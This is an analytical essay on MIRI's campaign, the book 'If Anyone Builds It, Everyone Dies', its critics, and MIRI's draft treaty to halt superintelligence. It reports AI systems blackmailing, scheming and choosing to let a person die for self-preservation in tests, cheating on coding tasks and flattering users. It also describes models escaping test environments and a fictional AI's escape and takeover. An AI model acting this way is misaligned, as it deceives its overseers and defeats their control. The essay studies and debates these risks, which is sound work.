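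In autumn 2026 MIRI had much more news to respond to. As recently as March, a podcast episode from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), had described extinction as a subject people had dropped and Soares as someone who had not moved on. In September Coxon resigned, writing that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had over 115 million views within about a day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). MIRI opened its next newsletter, "Meeting the moment", by declaring that the global conversation on AI had begun. In the newsletter, MIRI cited Coxon's resignation, calls from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown, and a series of incidents with rogue AI systems.

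MIRI caused none of those events directly. The comparison with *The AI Doc* is uneven, since viewing a post takes a second and seeing a film at the cinema takes an evening, but it suggests that the largest waves come from outside MIRI. If so, the more useful part of MIRI's work may be the rock content that people find when they look for information afterward.

### Whether the message drives people away

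The people who advised MIRI to be diplomatic worried that an extreme message would repel experts and possible allies, including people who want some regulation. One such critic wrote *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply in Persuasion to an article by Miotti. He supports government standards and independent testing for powerful AI systems, but he regards the extinction scenario as science fiction and thinks it could drown out a more sober debate. A milder campaign might have gained his help with testing rules, but it would not have gained his support for a halt because he rejects the reason for one.

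The disagreement also reaches people inside AI companies who take the danger seriously. In July 2026 some of them signed a statement asking Washington to support international work on tools for "pacing" AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later. That is close to MIRI's off switch, so the two sides could cooperate on it. Cooperation would be harder if the signatories thought that any step they supported would help a campaign to shut down their work.

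MIRI replies that it never needed most experts to agree, and that people respect candour even when they disagree. For example, Clark (2025), in *Import AI 421*, told his readers the title of MIRI's forthcoming book so that they would know the institute's position, but still led the newsletter with MIRI's paper on the technical tools for slowing or stopping AI. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that MIRI wants to stop. Against Moloch's *AI Radar #27* disagrees with MIRI on some critical points but appreciates its principled approach. However, both writers already followed AI safety closely, and they may be unusually patient with a message that would put off an economist or a civil servant.

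Soares sometimes softens the message. He told Exame that people should read the book's title as a common-sense warning, like saying that everyone will die if the bus goes over a cliff. A tree might catch the bus, he said, but the passengers should stop it before they argue about the exact odds. A sceptical expert can accept this more easily than a flat prediction, but many more people will see the title than will hear this explanation of it. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the book, which says of its claim that everyone would die, "We do not mean that as hyperbole."

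An experiment could help settle the matter. Researchers could give two similar groups the same account of the danger, followed by a call for a halt for one group and a call for stricter testing for the other. They could then compare how many people each version persuaded, and whether the call for a halt made other AI safety groups look more or less reasonable.

The closest thing to a test of this in MIRI's own reporting is a survey at Soares's book talk at Harvard, which measured the audience's views on existential risk from AI before and after he spoke. MIRI reported that the survey showed the talk "made waves", but gave no figures. Even a large shift would show only that a blunt talk can change the views of people who chose to attend it. Nobody there heard a moderate version for comparison, and people put off by the title probably didn't attend.

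## The 2025 book and its reception

The book that Soares discussed at Harvard, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is the largest project of MIRI's campaign so far. According to MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025), the staff worked on it for 18 months, mostly behind the scenes, before Little, Brown published it in the United States on 16 September 2025. The British edition followed two days later. In *Yudkowsky and Soares Announce Major New Book*, Bensinger quoted Yudkowsky as calling the book probably the best of the "desperate hopes remaining" that people could do anything about.

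The book is short, at about 60,000 words, and assumes no knowledge of AI. It is written mainly for people who have never followed the debate, so MIRI tested drafts mostly on people who knew nothing about the subject.

### The argument

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) claims that superintelligence would cause human extinction if people built it with anything like current techniques and understanding. The title leaves out this condition, which later became a point of dispute.

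Yudkowsky and Soares start from the premise that developers train AI systems instead of writing them, so nobody can type in the right values or check which ones a system has. They call such systems "grown, not crafted".

The book next argues that training produces goals nobody chose, and compares this to evolution. Someone who knew only that natural selection favours reproduction would not have predicted that people would love ice cream or that peacocks would grow enormous tails. Similarly, training may reward something other than what developers think they are asking for. The system may then develop motives that differ from what was rewarded, and may act on them in new ways once it has more power.

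Suppose a company wants a helpful chatbot and trains it on users' ratings. The ratings reward answers that people like, which are not always the helpful ones. The chatbot might come to seek signs of approval for their own sake. While it is weak, the best way to get those signs is to give pleasant answers. A far more powerful system might find ways to get them that don't involve users at all.

The book then argues that goals like these would be fatal to people, because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. It argues that a world full of flourishing people is unlikely to be the most efficient way to satisfy a strange goal, just as people building houses have no reason to use a prime number of stones. The book also answers several objections, including that an AI might trade with humans or keep them as pets.

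Three chapters tell a story about an AI called Sable to show how a superintelligence could win a conflict. Its maker, Galvanic, leaves it to think for sixteen hours overnight using several new techniques. Sable works out that it wants more skills, finds a way around the training meant to keep it in its data centre, and takes over the world within months, relying heavily on biotechnology. Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately gave Sable little ability to improve itself until after it had won, to show that the danger does not depend on runaway self-improvement.

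*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that humanity would have only one attempt at preventing its extinction by AI. Engineers can test an AI and correct their mistakes while it is too weak to defeat humanity, but every safety method must already work once it is strong enough, because a failure would leave nobody to try again.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concludes that nobody should build a superintelligence. It proposes banning ownership of more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and its website has a draft treaty. It asks readers who are not persuaded to at least support an off switch.

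### The online supplement

MIRI put most of its answers to expert objections on the book's website. In the comments on Soares's announcement, *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, a reader asked whether he had tested the text on people who knew about AI and accepted that it posed some risk but doubted the claim in the book's title. Soares answered that MIRI had spent plenty of time honing its arguments with such people, and that this material would go in the online resources.

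The supplement discusses whether several superintelligences might keep one another in check, whether slower progress would make people safer, and which behaviour of current AI systems counts as evidence. It leaves open whether a single AI would come to dominate. On slow progress, it compares AI to dragons that people have tried to enslave and that will roast their masters once fully grown, however long that takes.

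The book contains many stories and analogies, while much of the supporting detail is elsewhere. This made it easier to read but also easier to criticise. One commenter worried that by writing for outsiders, the authors would produce eloquent allegories and have no time for the explanation that might convince experts, whose support the commenter thought a treaty would need.

### The launch

MIRI ran the launch as a campaign with pre-order targets. In May 2025, Bensinger told supporters that 10,000 pre-orders would probably put the book on the bestseller list, that 20,000 almost certainly would, and that 50,000 would make it "the talk of the town".

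Pre-orders count as first-week sales, which determine a book's place on the bestseller list. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares explained that early orders also affect how many copies the publisher prints, and therefore how prominently shops display the book. He particularly wanted orders before the print runs planned for mid-June and mid-July.

Bulk orders did not help, and MIRI told supporters that buying copies only to inflate the sales figures was a bad idea, though five or ten for friends and family were generally fine. People who pre-ordered could attend online events, including a conversation between Soares and Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why. Several early commenters complained about the cover, and one had at first thought the book was self-published.

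MIRI also sent advance copies to public figures. MIRI's *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) includes praise from former US Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, geneticist George Church and computer security expert Bruce Schneier. Several former national security officials also endorsed the book. Its supporters eventually ranged from the actor Whoopi Goldberg to Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. They also included Tallinn, who helps fund MIRI through SFF.

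Not everyone who praised the book agreed with it. Jon Wolfsthal, Barack Obama's former adviser on nuclear security, called it a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly lead to human annihilation. But Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, wrote that he was sceptical that the current path leads to extinction, though he thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, told readers that they did not have to agree with the predictions to find the book worthwhile. These endorsements show that people with relevant experience take the subject seriously, but they lend less support to the claim in the book's title.

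Many officials and congressional staff who saw advance copies declined to comment publicly, often after praising the book in private. MIRI took this as a sign that policymakers were not yet ready to discuss the issue openly. That may be right, but officials risk little by praising a book in private, and the praise may have been mere politeness.

Around release day, *The New York Times* published a profile of Yudkowsky, *The Atlantic* ran an edited excerpt, and Soares appeared on Bannon's *War Room* podcast. Interviews with CNN, NPR, *The Ezra Klein Show* and the podcaster Sam Harris followed. MIRI said in December that the authors' appearances had received millions of views. It also offered to support reading groups and published discussion questions for them.

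### Sales, editions and income

Yudkowsky and Soares's book appeared on the *New York Times* nonfiction list at numbers 8 and 7. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it ranked early on at number 8 in Apple Books nonfiction and number 2 in the UK. *The New Yorker*, *The Guardian* and Audible named it among the best books of 2025, and its British publisher also lists it as a *New Statesman* book of the year.

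No sales total seems to be public. The book's place on the bestseller list is weak evidence of interest beyond MIRI's supporters, because MIRI had organised them to buy early. MIRI wrote in March 2026 that the book might never have made the list without their help. The end-of-year lists are better evidence of wider interest, since supporters could not get the book onto them by buying copies.

By March 2026, the book was out in Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian. Dutch, Brazilian Portuguese and Japanese editions were scheduled for that spring, and MIRI expected German and Mandarin ones later in the year. The Mandarin edition could matter most for MIRI's plan, since an international halt would need China's agreement. The bookseller The Nile's listing for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026) gave a paperback release date of 17 September 2026. MIRI also gave away 1,000 copies of the Amazon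 e-book in 2026.

The book cost MIRI far more to produce and promote than it has earned, according to MIRI's December 2025 appeal. The authors had warned before publication that they would not "ever see a dime" unless sales dramatically exceeded their expectations. MIRI gave no breakdown of the costs, but the project took many months of staff time and an outside publicist. MIRI regards the book as a way to raise the alarm, so giving copies away makes sense even though it adds to the loss.

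### Newspapers and magazines

MIRI described journalists' reactions as polarised, with some calling the book a must-read and others dismissing it. In its release-day post, MIRI named the coverage in *The Times* and the *San Francisco Chronicle* as favourites. *The Guardian* chose the book as a book of the year. The British publisher's advertising quotes the newspaper's line that Yudkowsky's answer to whether people should worry is "emphatically yes", which is a description of his view, not a judgement on whether he is right.

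The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* called the book the scariest of the year and said the only question that mattered was whether its central claim was correct. Transformer's *Book Review* said the book should be a wake-up call but was a chore to read.

The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025) dismissed the book as a blend of poor science fiction, weak technical analysis and bad geopolitics. In the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Chilson's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026) objected that the book makes an extraordinary claim without the extraordinary evidence it needs. Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), in the legal and security publication Lawfare, was more cautious, treating the argument as unproven.

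Some people who already worried about AI were disappointed too. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the EA Forum, is by a reader who had been excited about the book and expected a detailed account of how modern AI works and why current safety methods would fail, but did not find one.

### New technology, same conclusion

Clara Collier, who also worries about superintelligence, wrote one of the most detailed critical reviews, *More Was Possible*, for the magazine *Asterisk*. Collier objected that MIRI's story had barely changed since 2008 although the technology had changed completely. Back then, Yudkowsky expected programmers to write AI by hand and doubted that neural networks had much potential, but he already thought that a superintelligence would end up with uncontrollable alien values. The book reaches the same conclusion from the fact that nobody writes modern AI by hand.

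Collier thought this made the evidence look selective. If a superintelligence would be dangerous however people built it, the details of modern training should not matter much. But if they do matter, some are encouraging, because today's systems learn from human writing, which contains human values and ways of thinking. The book cites Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that behaved like a jealous lover toward a journalist in 2023. Collier replied that jealousy is hardly alien and that such open hostility has since become very rare.

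Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He agreed that the danger does not depend on a particular design. He said the book discusses current systems because readers know them and because they show how little developers understand about what they make. He also disputed Collier's account of the older theory. He remembered the problem as always having been that nobody knew how to specify the right values by hand or how to design a process that would reliably produce them. Training a neural network is a way to produce values without specifying them by hand, but he denied that developers had solved the problem even for today's chatbots.

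Harms explains how the conclusion could survive a change of technology. If the difficulty is specifying what people want, a new way of building AI would not necessarily remove it. But his answer also limits how much current failures can strengthen the book's argument. If the old argument was already sound, "grown, not crafted" is one more reason for concern, and the authors should give similar weight to evidence that training sometimes works well.

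### One attempt or many

Collier also argued that the book's case depends on AI improving very suddenly, an assumption the book hardly defends. If progress is gradual, developers can learn from weaker systems and will have more than one chance to get alignment right.

Harms compared the situation to an asteroid heading for Earth. Engineers may have learned a great deal from earlier space missions, but they would still have only one chance to deflect it. He agreed that slow progress would help. An AI that tried to take over and failed would give researchers useful information, but not experience with one that could succeed.

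Collier then conceded she had been wrong to say the book depended on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly and repeatedly improves itself. She still thought the book depended on a sharp break between the dangerous AI and earlier ones, because Sable gains overnight the will and ability to escape. Another commenter disagreed, pointing out that earlier systems in the story had similar thoughts but were not capable enough to act on them.

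She also questioned the idea of a single threshold. An AI might exceed human experts and still be unable to take over the world, for example because biological experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. Biologists she had consulted were very sceptical that an AI could skip those experiments. Events between those two points would depend on how people and other AI systems responded.

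The exchange narrowed the disagreement to whether lessons from weaker systems will hold for stronger ones. The events of 2026 partly support both sides. The incidents with rogue AI that MIRI cites show that existing safety methods fail in practice. The calls for a slowdown from inside the industry are the kind of response to early warnings that Collier thought possible, though they will not make anyone safer unless companies or governments act on them.

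### Whether evidence could count against it

The sharpest attack on the book's method came from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. This gives them an interest in the outcome, though it does not make their argument wrong. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they argued that nobody could prove the book's theory wrong in time, because it makes no testable predictions about the systems that come before a superintelligence. A reader of MIRI's 2024 communications strategy had made much the same complaint.

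The online supplement has the closest thing to an answer, although the authors wrote it before the essay. It lists six kinds of behaviour as evidence that AI systems have alien drives:

- Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, blackmailed people, schemed and wrote self-spreading computer programs in tests.
- Several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves in a scenario that Anthropic had invented.
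- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT flattered its users excessively after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that these cases fit their theory much better than the view that making AI nice is easy. Barnett and colleagues replied that every item on the list is recognisably human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a real person. They added that this behaviour is rare among the millions of conversations people have with AI each day, and that models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because developers found problems and fixed them.

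The supplement also warns that friendly behaviour is little evidence of an AI's motives, because companies train chatbots to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compared this to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. That could be true, but there is no reason to believe it without specific evidence. However, companies reward chatbots for sounding friendly, while nobody has spent months rewarding the coworker for looking generous, so there is a particular reason to discount what chatbots say.

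Barnett and colleagues also rejected the comparison between training and evolution. Natural selection can change only genes, which hold far less information than a brain and none of what the brain learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. They thought training was more like raising a child. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too, and by the same reasoning developers mostly get what they train for.

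The evolutionary analogy is a large part of the book's case for unpredictable goals, so this is a serious challenge to its second step. But it does not show that training is reliable enough, since upbringing also produces people who cheat when nobody is watching. One commenter on the essay thought the argument over alien motives missed the point, because a human with superhuman powers and ordinary selfishness would also be very dangerous.

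The recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and attacked real systems weaken the claim that fixing problems one at a time steadily makes AI safer. They do not settle whether the motives behind such behaviour are alien or human, because breaking rules to complete a task is consistent with both, and Barnett and colleagues had already named this kind of cheating as a plausible future risk. To meet their objection, MIRI would need to say in advance what it expects from the next few generations of AI. For example, it could predict that more capable models will hide their misconduct more often despite better training. A steady fall in such behaviour, confirmed without relying on the models' own statements, would then count against MIRI's theory.

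### The certainty and the remedy

Some of the most sympathetic reviewers accepted much of the argument but not its confidence. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, on the EA Forum, the reviewer was "quite sympathetic" to the claim that a superintelligence built with techniques like today's would kill everyone, but objected that the book often drops that condition and implies that any superintelligence would. The reviewer doubted the further steps needed to reach the broader claim because, for instance, methods could improve before anyone builds a superintelligence.

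Collier made a similar point in her exchange with Harms. She would have agreed with a book whose title said there was an unacceptably high chance that everyone would die. She thought Yudkowsky and Soares had taken on the much harder task of proving that no existing plan could work.

An argument with several uncertain steps rarely supports near-certainty. If a reader gives each of four steps a 90 per cent chance of being right, assuming the earlier ones are right, the chance that all four are right is about 66 per cent. That is much less than the title suggests, but most people would still consider that risk far too high.

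Harms partly accepted the criticism. He said that he and some others at MIRI were more optimistic than Yudkowsky, and that critics could dispute the level of confidence while telling the world that the risk was too high. Collier reported that Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander, another prominent blogger, had done roughly that, recommending the book to general readers although they were much less certain than its authors. Alexander observed in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that MIRI and its more moderate critics each sincerely believe their own message and also happen to think it is better public relations.

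The proposed limit on chips also divided people who take the risk seriously. Collier wrote that mainstream AI safety organisations see such policies as impossible to carry out and ruinous to the world economy. Harms replied that eight of the chips cost over $200,000, so the rule would not affect ordinary computer users. The supplement adds that people could keep using existing AI tools, and supports exceptions for medical AI with adequate oversight.

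Harms conceded that a halt would leave people poorer than they might have been if the next generation of AI turned out to be safe and very productive, and he expected technology shares to fall. But he distinguished giving up possible gains from wrecking the existing economy. His reply addresses the economic cost of the limit better than it addresses Collier's doubt that anyone could carry it out, since governments would first have to find the chips and agree on who may inspect them.

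## The international halt MIRI proposes

MIRI's Technical Governance Team has worked since 2024 on how governments could find AI chips and who would inspect them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how one country could check another's claims about its AI projects. Scher and Thiergart found that many of the ideal technical tools did not exist yet, but that countries could often make up for this by giving inspectors more access, for example to data centres. The team still takes this approach, requiring inspectors on site where chips cannot reliably report what they are doing.

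The following year, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compared four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. (Peter Barnett works at MIRI and is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) In one, the US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. Barnett and Scher preferred another, in which countries first build an off switch and later use it to halt work on the most capable AI. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agenda, this is the only path without an unacceptably high level of catastrophic harm.

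The team then worked with Soares, Yudkowsky and others to set out what a halt would involve in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which MIRI put on the book's website in September 2025. Two months later the team published an expanded draft of fifteen articles, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Each article has a commentary and precedents, mostly from arms control. The four researchers describe their numbers as guesses and accept that no government is ready to sign. They add that a precedent shows only that countries can adopt a measure, not that it will work against superintelligence.

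### Who joins and who decides

The United States and China would join first because most frontier AI development takes place there. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The draft is therefore meant for every country to join.

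The two countries would form an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could add members later. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training plans and propose new limits. In an emergency, the body's head could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China does not recognise it as a state. Taiwan could accept inspections without becoming a member, as it already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons.

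### Limits on training

The draft measures the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They propose these rules:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| A new model, up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| A new model, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval in advance, then monitoring |
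| A new model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would cover training runs smaller than some that companies have already completed. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the team set the limits low because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take.

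People could keep using existing models. Governments could not recall the many that anyone can download, but they could stop developers from substantially improving existing models. The Technical Body could also exempt uses it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

### Counting and watching the chips

Each country would have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. The H100 is an AI chip from Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay in place and admit inspectors, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a larger site and use it remotely. Countries would update their registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

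This limit is twice the eight chips that Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in their book. Scher and colleagues would let the Technical Body lower it to eight, but smaller clusters are harder to find. They consider a data centre with 100,000 chips easy to find and one with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

New chips would be easier to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits on them. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to its declared facility.

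Inspectors would also need to tell training apart from inference, which means running a finished model. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so a data centre with slow cables could answer users' questions but not train a large model. Inspectors could also measure electricity use, install cameras and rerun some of an operator's declared work. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

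### Limits on research

Chip limits alone would not stop AI from improving, because researchers keep finding ways to get better results from the same amount of computation. The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient chips. The Technical Body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Research on narrow uses, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, could continue.

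The proposed halt would make it illegal to fund, teach or publish banned research. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. They acknowledge that US courts have never settled whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech.

Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The draft puts the technical staff of leading AI companies at about 5,000 people, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier models. Tracking the people who matter most now is therefore plausible, but it would not identify an unknown student with a good idea.

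### One training run under the rules

Suppose a company in Canada, a member country, wants to train a new general-purpose language model with 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Training on its 320 H100s would take about a week at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. The cluster is twenty times larger than the limit for unmonitored chips, so it is already in a declared facility. The planned run is twenty times the monitoring threshold but only a fifth of the size at which the ban begins, so the company may apply.

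The developer gives the Technical Body its training code, supervised access to all its data, and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors representing the United States and China come to the site, and both sides must approve the run in writing. The engineers may use only methods on an approved list, even if they have invented a better one. During the week of training, they may make small changes that the Technical Body approved in advance. The Technical Body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also test the finished model.

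If the run used ten times as much computation, it would be illegal unless the company obtained an exemption. The original 2 × 10²³ FLOP would also be illegal if the company used it to improve a model that predates the agreement, because the limit for that is 10²³ FLOP.

The company might instead try to avoid the inspectors by using 16 H100s in an office. The same run would then take about five months. It would break the rules, but few people would have reason to notice. Scher and colleagues accept this weakness because those 16 chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, a level they still expect to be safe with 2025 algorithms.

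### Cheating, leaving and ending the halt

Countries would use satellites and their intelligence services to look for secret projects. People who reported violations could get asylum for themselves and their families. A country could also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. If the Executive Council agreed, the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, though no country would have to accept more than twenty such inspections a year.

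As written, this procedure is weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because the council decides by consensus and each could block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to run independent checks, and would give them everything the Technical Body learns. But if one country's intelligence service suspected a secret laboratory in the other, it might have no agreed way to inspect it.

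States that stayed out could not normally buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, although they could still rent monitored chips in member countries. If a state tried to build superintelligence, members would usually start with sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the facility. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action. In 2023 Yudkowsky also wanted governments to enforce a moratorium, by force if necessary. The draft adds conditions for using force, such as a public explanation and a ban on annexing territory.

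A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or destroy its large chip clusters and would still face attack if it worked on superintelligence. North Korea is a warning because it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

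The agreement has no end date, and the halt could last for decades. Members might lift the halt once alignment researchers had solved related problems for years and broadly agreed on methods for superintelligence. They might also want controls against misuse and a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring. The draft leaves these conditions open. It also does not specify how much agreement among researchers would be enough, which could become a serious dispute after twenty years of waiting.

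### Whether the limits would hold

Better algorithms could make the limits useless. According to the draft's estimate, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without telling anyone.

Scher and colleagues give this as their main reason for restricting research. The Technical Body could also lower the limits as methods improved. But in December 2025, a month after the draft came out, MIRI published an analysis by its governance team, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Catch-up progress is the rate at which the computing power needed to match existing AI abilities falls. If that rate continued, the fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² would take about fourteen months. The halt would then depend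 mainly on the research ban, which is harder to check than the chip rules because a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new method in secret.

The draft also assumes that existing models cannot do much AI research themselves, which it describes as probably still true in August 2025. The longer governments wait, the harder the plan gets to carry out, because if models gain this ability before a halt begins, inspectors will have to check what people use AI for as well as what they train. That would be far more intrusive and might not be possible.

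A second worry is that countries could hide chips. By the draft's figures, about 400 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, and Scher and colleagues are not sure anyone could find a cluster that small. Their low limit leaves some margin for hidden clusters. A run a hundred times larger would need about 13,000 chips for three months, and they think intelligence services could probably find a data centre that big. But this margin shrinks as algorithms improve, so hidden chips become more dangerous if the research ban fails.

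Some of the detection methods are also still only proposals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a review from outside MIRI that drew on 18 expert interviews, found that researchers had proposed many ways to check compliance but did not clearly understand how to combine them. If the checks are combined poorly, one might create a weakness that another does not cover. In 2026, projects connected with MIRI's team studied secret training across scattered sites and limits on the connections between chips.

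### The danger of a strong enforcer

After the October 2025 open letter called for a prohibition on superintelligence, the policy writer Dean Ball objected that any concrete version "would not feel nice to sign". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, replied that the alternative, building superintelligence soon after it became possible, would not feel nice to sign either. MIRI's draft is a concrete version, and it supports Ball's point, because a person who signs it accepts secret research, inspectors from a rival power and possible air strikes.

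Scher and colleagues agree that a government could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but they argue that the present course is more dangerous, because if a company built a superintelligence that did what its makers wanted, one to ten people might control it. They would limit new government powers to a narrow purpose, and they note that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict exports.

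The comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is close. If it is not, the halt would bring new surveillance to prevent something that might still be many years away. The draft avoids creating a world army, because its members keep their own forces and the Technical Body has none. But this leaves the strongest countries with the most freedom. The United States or China could attack a suspected project in a small state and then veto any finding that it had acted wrongly. Neither could safely do the same to the other, since both have nuclear weapons.

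### Whether China would agree

MIRI responds to doubts about China with a collection of public statements, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which goes back to 2017 and includes remarks by senior leaders, diplomats and scientists. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control". That September, a Chinese standards body warned that AI might improve itself faster than people could foresee or control, and listed deception and resistance to shutdown among the risks. Yi Zeng, a scientist who helps lead China's AI safety institute, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction.

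These statements show that the subject is respectable in China and that an American negotiator would not have to introduce it. None of them commits China to a halt. The closest may be a 2023 remark by China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", but that calls only for an off switch. The memo includes only encouraging remarks, and a fair picture would also include science minister Yin Hejun's description of AI as key to national power.

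Even if both governments were willing, an agreement could fail because nobody had the skill or authority to carry it out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither country has institutions that bring together the people who can test AI models, the security services, the diplomats and the top political leaders.

The American signature may be at least as hard to get as the Chinese one. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the US lead in AI among the drawbacks of their plan, and the draft gives China an equal veto. A country that is behind has less to lose from a freeze. MIRI's reply to both governments is that neither gains from winning a race if the winner's AI kills everyone. That will persuade only leaders who believe the danger is real, and the draft acknowledges that in mid-2025 the leaders of both countries were not worried enough.

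### What people would give up

Introducing Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), an interview with Bourgon, the host asks why superintelligence would be so alluring if it could speed up medicine, science and education. A halt would delay those benefits. Scher and colleagues accept this drawback, much as Harms did in his exchange with Collier, but argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is far above the risk governments tolerate from other technologies.

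The strength of this reply depends on how long the halt lasts. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that a superintelligence would end all those deaths as soon as someone built it. The number of people who would die during a halt of about fourteen years would then equal the expected number of deaths from a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone now alive. This calculation favours building superintelligence, because no technology would work that fast and because it leaves out people who might live in the future. Someone who gives weight to future generations could accept a much longer halt, but a person who cares mainly about people alive today has good reason to ask whether twenty years of waiting would make superintelligence safer.

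Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might already reduce the risk substantially. They ask governments to prepare for a longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and because governments could always end a long halt early. Ending it early may be politically harder than they assume, because an international body with inspectors, a budget and two governments holding vetoes could be hard to close down.

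### A halt, an off switch and a slower race

Leaders of AI companies have proposed milder measures. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing.

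Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a more detailed plan in July. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would move toward superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The extra time would help governments deal with job losses and concentrated power as well as the risk of losing control.

Pacing slows the development of more capable AI, while a halt stops it until the conditions for resuming are met. An off switch consists only of the inspectors, legal powers and technical tools governments would need to stop development, and MIRI expects it to lead to a halt later.

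MIRI's halt would prohibit a company from training a model ten times larger than any before it. Under a pacing agreement, the company might wait a year while evaluators studied the previous model, and then train the new one. With an off switch, the company could also train the model, but governments could order every company to stop if the evaluators found something alarming, and could check that they had stopped.

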